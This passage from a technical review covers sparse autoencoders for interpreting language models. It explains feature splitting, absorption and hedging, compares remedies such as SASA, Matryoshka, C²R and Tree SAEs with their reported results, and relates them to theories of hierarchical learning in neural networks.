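*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the argument to features with any number of dimensions $d$. It considers all the values a feature can take at one strength $t$, which lie on a sphere of radius $t$. The covering number $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of directions that can reconstruct every one of these values to within $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ directions at a time. The feature splits when $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) > k$, because different values then need different sets of latents. The paper proves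 that if $k < d$,

$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, and the values within $\varepsilon$ of that space form a band on the sphere. The band is thin in $d-k$ directions, so its area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions has at most $kN^k$ subsets of $k$ or fewer directions, each of which gives one band. Together the bands must cover a region of fixed size, so $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the result.

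For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles the bound. For a ten-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 9, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 512. If five latents can be active for that feature, halving the error only doubles the bound. If all ten can be active, ten orthogonal directions reconstruct the feature exactly and there is no splitting. These counts assume that activations can be negative, and an SAE that permits only positive ones may need twice as many directions.

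The theorem requires the feature to take every value in some patch of the sphere. Seven isolated points, such as the days of the week, don't meet this requirement, and neither does a curve through ten dimensions, which a timeline might form. With one active latent, the number of directions needed to cover a smooth curve grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve passes through. The theorem also requires that fewer than $d$ latents be available for the feature. Many SAEs activate dozens of latents per token, so a circle doesn't meet this second requirement unless other features use nearly all of those latents.

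In a test on synthetic data, a tighter limit on the number of active latents made SAEs split larger features across many more latents. Each activation combined four of 256 features with known dimensions, and TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents learned to reconstruct them. At an L0 of 64, features with 16 dimensions used about 32 latents each. At an L0 of 32, or an average of eight active latents per active feature, they used about 647. Features with four dimensions used about eight in both cases. Explained variance for the larger features fell from 93% to 47%, so the extra latents did not make up for the lower limit.

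An L1 penalty can favour extra directions even when enough latents are allowed to fire. Suppose a dictionary has $d$ orthogonal directions that span the feature's subspace. With the paper's halved squared error, a penalty weight of $\lambda$ makes each best activation too small by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along every direction. A new latent pointing diagonally between all of them overlaps with this error by $\lambda\sqrt d$, which is more than the penalty of $\lambda$ for activating it. For values spread evenly over the sphere, and $\lambda < t/\sqrt d$, the paper proves that any new direction within the subspace lowers the loss. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and does not apply to TopK.

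### Making a group of directions the unit

The paper proposes a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which divides the dictionary into groups of directions and applies sparsity to whole groups. For each input, the encoder computes several coordinates per group and keeps only the groups whose coordinates have the greatest combined length. An active group counts once toward the sparsity limit, however many of its coordinates it uses, and those coordinates can be negative. One group with at least two directions can therefore represent a circle, and rotating those directions within the group does not change what it represents. A further penalty shrinks the dimensions that a group does not need.

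The paper proves that in the idealized case of a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group spanning the feature's subspace, if the group is large enough and the extra penalty is small. This guarantee does not extend to several features mixed with noise.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained SASA on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 groups active per token. They compared it with three SAEs that had the same number of directions (24,576) and the same L0 (120). One was a Matryoshka SAE, whose nested sub-dictionaries must each reconstruct the input on their own. The results below are averages over three seeds.

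| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction quality preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, ten concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Prediction quality is 100% with the original activations left in place and 0% when zeros replace them. Absorption is how much other latents take over from the main ones for a concept. The last row shows how well a description written by a language model predicts when a latent or group fires. SASA had the least absorption, but its reconstructions were slightly worse and its groups were harder to describe.

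The result for concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours, partly reflects the scoring, which treated a SASA group of six directions as one unit but scored the other SAEs one latent at a time. SASA's advantage was less consistent in the first-letter test, which used single coordinates for every method. SASA had the lowest average absorption in only four of the nine combinations of width and L0.

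A fairer comparison limited every method to six directions per family and used a linear classifier to identify which member was present, such as which weekday. The classifier reached 86.2% accuracy with SASA and 68.9% with the best of the other SAEs. This suggests that SASA's groups keep related values together.

The researchers also intervened on Mistral 7B. Adding a vector from the group for months raised the probability of a month name as the next token from 5.6% to 78.7%, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 5.9%. When they removed the group's subspace from prompts where the model predicted a month, the probability fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, so much of the information about months lay outside that subspace. Grouping reduced the splitting but did not end it. Eight SASA groups responded selectively to month names, compared with 77 latents in a published SAE for the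 same layer, though that SAE was also twice as wide.

### How common are features of this kind?

Engels and colleagues found only a few clear cases of features that were not single directions. They ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by combining two scores for how irreducible each group appeared. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, but the months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. They did not know whether they had failed to interpret other high-ranking groups, whether their method had missed features, or whether such features are rare.

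Grouping latents by cosine similarity probably misses some features that span several directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of grouping latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Cosine similarity failed to group the latents by concept, but statistics on which latents fire together or exclude one another succeeded. The comparison used only three latents per concept. The better method also revealed a feature the team had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

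Bhalla and colleagues describe curved, multi-dimensional structures, which they call manifolds, as ubiquitous in language models. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as temperature, age or colour, and found that the activations formed smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation along some of these also changed the model's output smoothly. This is good evidence that the model uses several dimensions for these concepts, but not that most concepts are like this, because the team chose concepts that vary continuously.

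Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) also report in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that multi-dimensional features are very common. Each of their latents computes a quadratic function of the activation, so a single latent can respond to an ellipsoidal region. They criticize earlier autoencoders for finding whatever geometry their design assumes. The same concern applies to their own method, which is built to find curved regions and may describe simpler features as curved.

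An SAE may not divide a feature with several dimensions into non-overlapping parts. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the latents for a concept overlapped and were partly redundant. Reconstructing a concept well took many more latents than the concept had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, which recurs once every decade, while others carried information about the decade.

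*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, latents divided bracket depth (the number of brackets currently open) quite cleanly, with some peaking at specific depths. The size of a number took up four or five dimensions, but its latents responded erratically, and none became steadily more active as the number grew.

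In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) make the best argument that slicing is uncommon. They were concerned that an SAE might use its latents for ever thinner slices of common features and never learn rare ones. In one simulation with a single feature that could be sliced this way, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra slices declines.

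SAEs with an L1 penalty used dozens of latents on a circle of fixed radius. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, more latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each sign. Real features probably vary in this way. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle in GPT-2 was closer to a cone, with a radius that depended on how strongly the feature was present.

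A likely reason is that these SAEs use a fixed threshold to decide when a latent fires. A point 60 degrees from a latent's direction and twice as far from the origin has the same projection onto the latent as a point directly in line with it, so a threshold cannot isolate a narrow range of directions. TopK SAEs instead keep the latents with the highest activations, so they can select the nearest direction at any radius. The result may not apply to them, although TopK SAEs in the synthetic test also used about two latents per dimension when the limit on active latents was high.

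Michaud and colleagues also looked for thin slices in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. If latents divide a plane finely, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, but few latents did. In one dictionary, whenever the team checked a latent with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, that neighbour never fired. This is evidence only against very thin slices, because wider slices have less similar neighbours. Sixteen latents evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours at a similarity of 0.92, and seven weekday latents would have neighbours at 0.62.

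The same check on Inception-v1, an image classifier, did find a meaningful share of latents with nearly identical neighbours. These latents could each cover a small part of a multi-dimensional image feature, or they could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

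## What happens to the general feature once the specific ones appear?

In the punctuation example, the split dictionary did not need a parent latent because every input also contained one of the four children. But most real categories have members that no specific latent covers. Suppose that half of the inputs now contain only the parent direction $\mathbf{p}$, perhaps because they are brackets and dashes, and the other half are divided evenly among the four children. As before, the dictionary has no bias.

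The four split latents cannot reconstruct $\mathbf{p}$ alone, since each of them also adds a child direction. A fifth latent along $\mathbf{p}$ solves this, and the dictionary becomes

$$\left\{\mathbf{p},\ \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_3}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_4}{\sqrt2}\right\}$$

This dictionary reconstructs every input exactly with one active latent, at a mean L1 of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \sqrt2 \approx 1.21$. The "true" dictionary also has five latents and reconstructs every input exactly, but it needs two active latents whenever a child is present, so its mean L1 is 1.50.

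In the sparser dictionary, one latent points exactly along $\mathbf{p}$ and fires only on punctuation. It looks like the general feature, but it misses half of the parent's occurrences because it never fires on commas, full stops, question marks or colons, a pattern called feature absorption.

A standard encoder can produce the pattern with one weighted sum per latent. The rows it needs are

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{parent}} = \mathbf{p} - (\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{c}_3+\mathbf{c}_4), \qquad \mathbf{w}_i = \sqrt2\,\mathbf{c}_i$$

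The parent's row gives 1 on a bracket and $1 - 1 = 0$ on a comma. Each child's row gives 1.41 on its own mark and 0 on everything else. None of these values is negative, so a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves them unchanged. The parent's decoder direction is still $\mathbf{p}$, but its encoder row now has a negative component for each child. That mismatch could help researchers detect absorption, or even work out which latents are children of which.

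Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025. They also prove that absorption can develop gradually in a dictionary. For one parent $\mathbf{f}_1$ and one child $\mathbf{f}_2$ at right angles, the child's latent can take over a share $\delta$ of the parent. The encoder rows are then $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, and the decoder directions are $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$. When both features occur, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The total activation is $2-\delta$, so each small step towards full absorption lowers the L1 penalty.

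The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises, so absorption lowers the total more than it would in an SAE with directions of fixed length. With length-one directions, the total is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which keeps falling as $\delta$ rises, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1.

The team confirmed the effect by training SAEs with four latents on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing when both were present, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct. A BatchTopK SAE showed the same pattern on a slightly larger problem without any L1 penalty.

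Absorption was partial in tests where the parent feature varied in strength or the hierarchy had exceptions, as happens with real features. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 with parent and child both at strength 1, and did not fire when the parent fell to 0.75. In another test, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1 when the parent was alone, so some absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy.

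### Measuring absorption with first letters

Measuring absorption in a language model requires knowing when the general latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used spelling because a word's first letter is unambiguous. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. The activation at the new word's token was the input to the SAE. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing.

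For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. They did this for all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the model's main activations. They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched, but no Gemma Scope SAE classified letters as well as the probes did. At low L0 the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

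One latent in layer 3 seemed to respond to words that start with S. It fired on nearly every such word tested, but not on "short". A different latent, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

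To test whether the model used that component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25 letters. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the output. Removing the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. They then deleted only the S-probe component from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the test. The effect disappeared, so this latent had been supplying the model with the first letter of "short".

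People usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, which can't reveal absorption. The examples for the S latent all start with S, and someone can find the missing words only if they already have a list of inputs that should activate it. Similarly, a fracture latent that didn't fire on hip fractures would still look correct from its strongest examples.

To count such cases automatically, the team first had to separate absorption from ordinary splitting. One SAE has separate latents for words starting with capital L and with small l, and both are easy to find and to interpret. The researchers therefore added latents to a small classifier one at a time and accepted each new one as part of the letter's main set if it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. They then collected the tokens on which none of the main latents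 fired but the probe was correct. Such a token counted as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other (a lead of at least 1.0) and a similarity to the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Absorption rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. They showed no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters. Absorption also occurred in the L1 and TopK SAEs trained on the two smaller models. The measured rate probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so interventions at the original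 word have little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. This works at every layer but gives weaker evidence that the model uses what the latent supplies.

Later teams measured absorption with SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests that includes a version of the first-letter task. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found a rate of 0.49 at an L0 of 40. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *C²R* paper proposes one of the remedies below, found 0.19 at an L0 of 100. The two teams used different training text, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference. Jin and colleagues also measured 0.15 on Llama 3 8B but less than 0.01 on Qwen3 8B, and the reason is unclear. Absorption occurs in many models, but the rate in one is a poor guide to the rate in another.

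### Why a narrower dictionary does not help

If width makes absorption worse, a narrower dictionary should reduce it, but narrowing causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls feature hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, the latent for one of them picks up part of the other's direction.

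The best single latent in the original punctuation example, which leaned 27 degrees away from $\mathbf{p}$ towards the children, was a case of this. The size of the lean is easy to calculate for one parent and one child. Suppose that the parent occurs alone with probability $a$ and together with the child with probability $b$, and that the only latent points at an angle $\varphi$ from the parent's direction towards the child's. If it fires with the best activation on each input, the squared length it reconstructs is, on average,

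$$a\cos^2\varphi + b\,(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)^2$$

This is greatest when

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2b}{a}$$

The angle is zero only if the child never occurs, so any hierarchy causes some hedging. In one of the paper's simulations, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.05. The formula gives an angle of 13 degrees, so the latent should contain 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. In the trained SAE, the ratio was about a quarter.

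A stronger L1 penalty doesn't correct this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding a component of the child feature to the latent never makes it fire on additional inputs. The penalty does help when two features are only positively correlated. A latent that includes a component of the second feature then also fires when that feature occurs alone, which increases the L1 penalty. In the simulations, the latent included the second feature at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty again had no effect.

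In the extended punctuation example, narrow and wide dictionaries go wrong in different ways:

| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | Mean L1 | Angle of general latent from $\mathbf{p}$ | Share of parent's occurrences on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 1 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 15° | 100% |
| Absorbed | 5 | 0 | 1.21 | 0° | 50% |
| "True" | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0° | 100% |

In the narrow dictionary, the general latent fires on the right inputs but points in the wrong direction. A latent exactly along $\mathbf{p}$ would leave a reconstruction error of 0.50, which training can reduce by moving the latent. In the wide dictionary, the general latent points in the right direction, but sparsity causes it to fire on the wrong inputs.

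To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made two copies. They added 64 new latents to one copy and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should have given up that part. They therefore compared each old latent's direction in the two copies. Writing $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ for the difference and $L$ for the number of old latents, they define the hedging degree as

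$$h = \frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|\Big)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{random}}$ does the same for 64 random ones. The method uses decoder directions because full absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction alone. That is true in the toy models, but in a real SAE other adjustments to the new latents might also count as hedging.

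On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents. So far, only this team has reported measuring hedging degree.

No width avoids both absorption and hedging as long as the dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features. Some general features will have latents alongside those of their children, which makes absorption more likely. Others will have children without latents, which makes hedging more likely. A sufficiently wide dictionary would end the hedging but make absorption most likely. Researchers have therefore proposed changing the training loss or the structure of the dictionary instead of searching for the right width.

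### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and add up the reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_k}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_k}$ uses only the first $m_k$ latents. (There is also a small term that keeps latents from going unused.)

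In the extended punctuation example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and the outer dictionary contains all five latents. If the parent latent fires on every mark, the inner dictionary has a squared error of 0.50. If it does not fire on commas and the other marks that have their own latents, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on half of the inputs, and its error is 1. The outer error is zero in both cases, so the additional term penalizes absorption. It does not protect a general latent that comes late in the order and shares its level with its children.

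The main experiment trained a Matryoshka SAE with five nested dictionaries, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and it needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, slightly less than BatchTopK's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Its scores on most tests stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other designs often got worse.

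However, an inner dictionary is narrow, so it is prone to hedging like any other narrow dictionary. In the example, tilting its latent 15 degrees towards the children would reduce its error from 0.50 to 0.43. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They report that adjusting each level's weight in the loss gives cleaner latents but eliminates neither fault. Bussmann and colleagues found only slight overlap between parent and child directions in their toy model, which suggests that hedging can be mild when the hierarchy is simple.

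The reduction in absorption is one of the few results here that other teams have checked, and most of their evidence supports it. Jin and colleagues trained each design five times with different seeds, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100:

| Training method | Absorption rate | Output score | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 | 1.10 |
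| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 | 1.04 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The output score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than replacing the activations with zeros. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions. Because Jin and colleagues were promoting a competing method, their result for Matryoshka is fairly strong support.

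The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs evidently does not hold in every setting. In the SASA comparison on GPT-2 Small, the Matryoshka SAE had more first-letter absorption than the TopK SAE. A third team, whose work on trees is discussed below, found less absorption with Matryoshka than with TopK on the same model at the same width. That team used L0 values from 32 to 80, while the SASA comparison used 120, which might explain the disagreement.

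### Penalizing inconsistency across a batch

Cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R) leaves the dictionary flat and adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a term proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ on every input in the batch, $\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative.

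In a batch of four brackets and one comma, two latents can represent the inputs with separate parent and comma directions. The parent latent then fires at 1 on all five inputs and the comma latent at 1 on the comma, so the L1 total is 6 and the latents' L2 norms across the batch add up to $\sqrt5 + 1 = 3.24$. With absorption, the parent latent fires at 1 on only the four brackets and the comma latent at $\sqrt2$ on the comma. The L1 total falls to 5.41, but the norms add up to $2 + \sqrt2 = 3.41$. An L1 penalty therefore favours absorption here, while a penalty on the sum of the norms favours separate directions.

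The norms alone would not prevent absorption entirely. If the comma latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the parent's activation on commas, Jin and colleagues show that their sum rises with $\alpha$ only once

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's own squared activations. In the small batch $A/B$ is 4, so the sum is lowest when the comma latent has absorbed a third of the parent. In their Gemma SAEs the median ratio was about 82, which lowers the threshold to about 10%. They found that 88% of the absorbing pairs met the condition.

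The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ probably matters more. It is zero for directions at right angles, so the separate dictionary has no penalty, while the absorbed one has a $\rho_{ij}^2$ of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.71. This would also explain why OrtSAE, which penalizes only the similarity of directions, comes so close to C²R in the table, where their confidence intervals for absorption overlap.

C²R reduced absorption by about two-thirds relative to BatchTopK without harming the output score. It adds little computation because the program calculates the penalty only on every fifth training step and looks for similar latents within blocks of 8,192. The penalty's strength has to stay moderate, because doubling it in a separate run reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but also lowered the output score from 0.963 to 0.952.

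In the paper's five-seed test, Matryoshka had less absorption than C²R, although the paper describes C²R as consistently the best method for absorption there. Matryoshka also had less on Llama 3 8B, at a deeper layer of Gemma and with other training text. C²R did better only on Qwen3 8B, where even BatchTopK had almost none. C²R's advantage is that it loses less reconstruction quality. So far, only its developers have reported results for it.

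Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could also push apart latents that are similar for good reasons. Latents for neighbouring parts of a circular feature, such as successive months, might be an example.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the latents in layers and assign each one either to a parent in an earlier layer or to a root that is always on. A child's activation becomes zero whenever its parent is silent:

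$$f^*_{\text{child}}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(\mathbf{x}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the comma latent is a child of the punctuation latent, it can no longer fire in the parent's place. Absorption is still possible, because the parent could fire at a tiny value that is just enough to allow the child to fire, or the comma latent could be a child of the root and absorb as before. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss therefore also sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, which encourages the parent to contribute to the reconstruction.

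A fixed tree would leave many children attached to parents that rarely fire, so during training the method periodically moves unused children to parents whose inputs still have a large total error. In one test on GPT-2 Small, this reduced the share of unused latents to almost zero in every layer. Without it, one layer had 8% unused latents. The researchers still list unused latents as a weakness of the design.

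Cao and colleagues also object to the usual way of finding parents and children in an ordinary SAE, which looks for latents that fire only when another latent does. One latent in their study responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual criterion, its children include a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fires weakly on those words. They therefore train a probe to recognize the inputs on which the child fires, and also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be similar to the probe's direction. The political latent fails this test, while latents for particular kinds of time expression pass.

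On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had clearly less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than either of the others. More of their parent-child pairs met both requirements, though this is partly because Cao and colleagues designed the training method to satisfy them. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they appear to cover different cases. No other team has yet reported tests of Tree SAEs.

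The same study included Matching Pursuit SAEs, another design intended to learn hierarchies. They had the best reconstructions, but more absorption than plain TopK SAEs.

Another weakness in the evidence for all three remedies is that the absorption scores come from spelling. First letters are convenient because the right answers are known, but they form an unusual hierarchy, with thousands of words under each letter and almost no levels in between. Performance on them may not carry over to other concepts. In the SASA comparison, the designs ranked differently on first letters than on concept families.

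## Does the network divide the concept, or only the dictionary that describes it?

Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs and the other remedies to keep a general latent alongside the specific ones. This makes most sense if the network itself represents the general concept. The specific latents in a wide dictionary are also more trustworthy if the network represents the specific concepts separately. Some of the evidence on both points comes from studies that did not use SAEs.

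### Networks learn broad distinctions first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices, $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{W}^1\mathbf{x}$, with no nonlinear step. A single matrix could compute the same result, but training two matrices follows a different path, which the researchers solved for exactly.

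The path depends on the correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition expresses these correlations as a sum of separate distinctions, each pairing a contrast between items with the properties that go with it. The singular value $s$ of a distinction measures how strongly it appears in the data.

Take a slightly extended version of their example, with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Every item therefore has three properties, of which it shares two with its partner and one with each item in the other pair. The matrix of shared properties is

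$$\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{Y} = \begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 7 for what all four items share, 3 for the difference between animals and plants, and 1 each for the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose. The singular values are their square roots: 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

Saxe and colleagues show that the time needed to learn a distinction, starting from small random weights, is about

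$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is the small initial strength of the distinction. The logarithm changes little, so the learning times are roughly in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.6. With a single weight matrix, the factor $1/s$ disappears and the network learns all the distinctions at about the same time. The table below applies the exact solutions to the four items, with an initial strength of 0.001.

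| Time, in units of $\tau$ | Common to all four | Animals or plants | Canary or salmon, oak or rose | All distinctions, single matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

For a while, the network with two matrices has a concept of "animal" but hardly distinguishes the two animals. Its prediction that a salmon can fly peaks at about 0.38 shortly after time 2.5, then falls back to zero, the correct value. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

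This differentiation is unlike splitting in a dictionary, where specific latents can replace the general one. In the network, the canary's activation keeps the component that separates animals from plants and gains another that separates the canary from the salmon. If real networks behave this way, they should contain both general and specific features after training.

The network's size also limits how many distinctions it can represent. With two neurons between its weight matrices, it can represent at most two, and the best choice is the two with the largest singular values. It would treat the canary and the salmon alike however long it trained, but a wider network could separate them.

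The theory also limits how finely a network can divide noisy data. Suppose that $K_o$ of $N_o$ items form a category with $K_f$ of $N_f$ properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability $p$ in members of the category, and everything else occurs with probability $q$. The network learns the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, a category with 40 items and 40 properties has a value of 1.26 and is learnable, while a category with 30 items and 30 properties has a value of 0.71 and is not. An SAE's loss has no such threshold, as the example of the thousand random latents showed.

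The exact solutions require a linear network, small initial weights, slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. However, a nonlinear network in an earlier simulation followed the same order, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. If the members of a category differ strongly from one another, the finer distinction can have the larger singular value, in which case the network learns it first.

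### Do neurons split as language models grow?

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for finer distinctions in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features of text, such as its language or the occupation of a person it names. For each feature, they trained linear classifiers limited to between 1 and 256 neurons. If one neuron was enough, it was probably largely devoted to that feature.

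On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, while there was little change for parts of speech and compound words. In the smallest models, some very simple properties of the text were easier to read from a few neurons than in larger ones.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the last pattern partly by neuron splitting. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A classifier restricted to one neuron would do worse on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions. The explanation is plausible, but the capital-letters example is hypothetical. The team measured how well single neurons identified a feature and did not trace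 one neuron in a small model to several in a large one.

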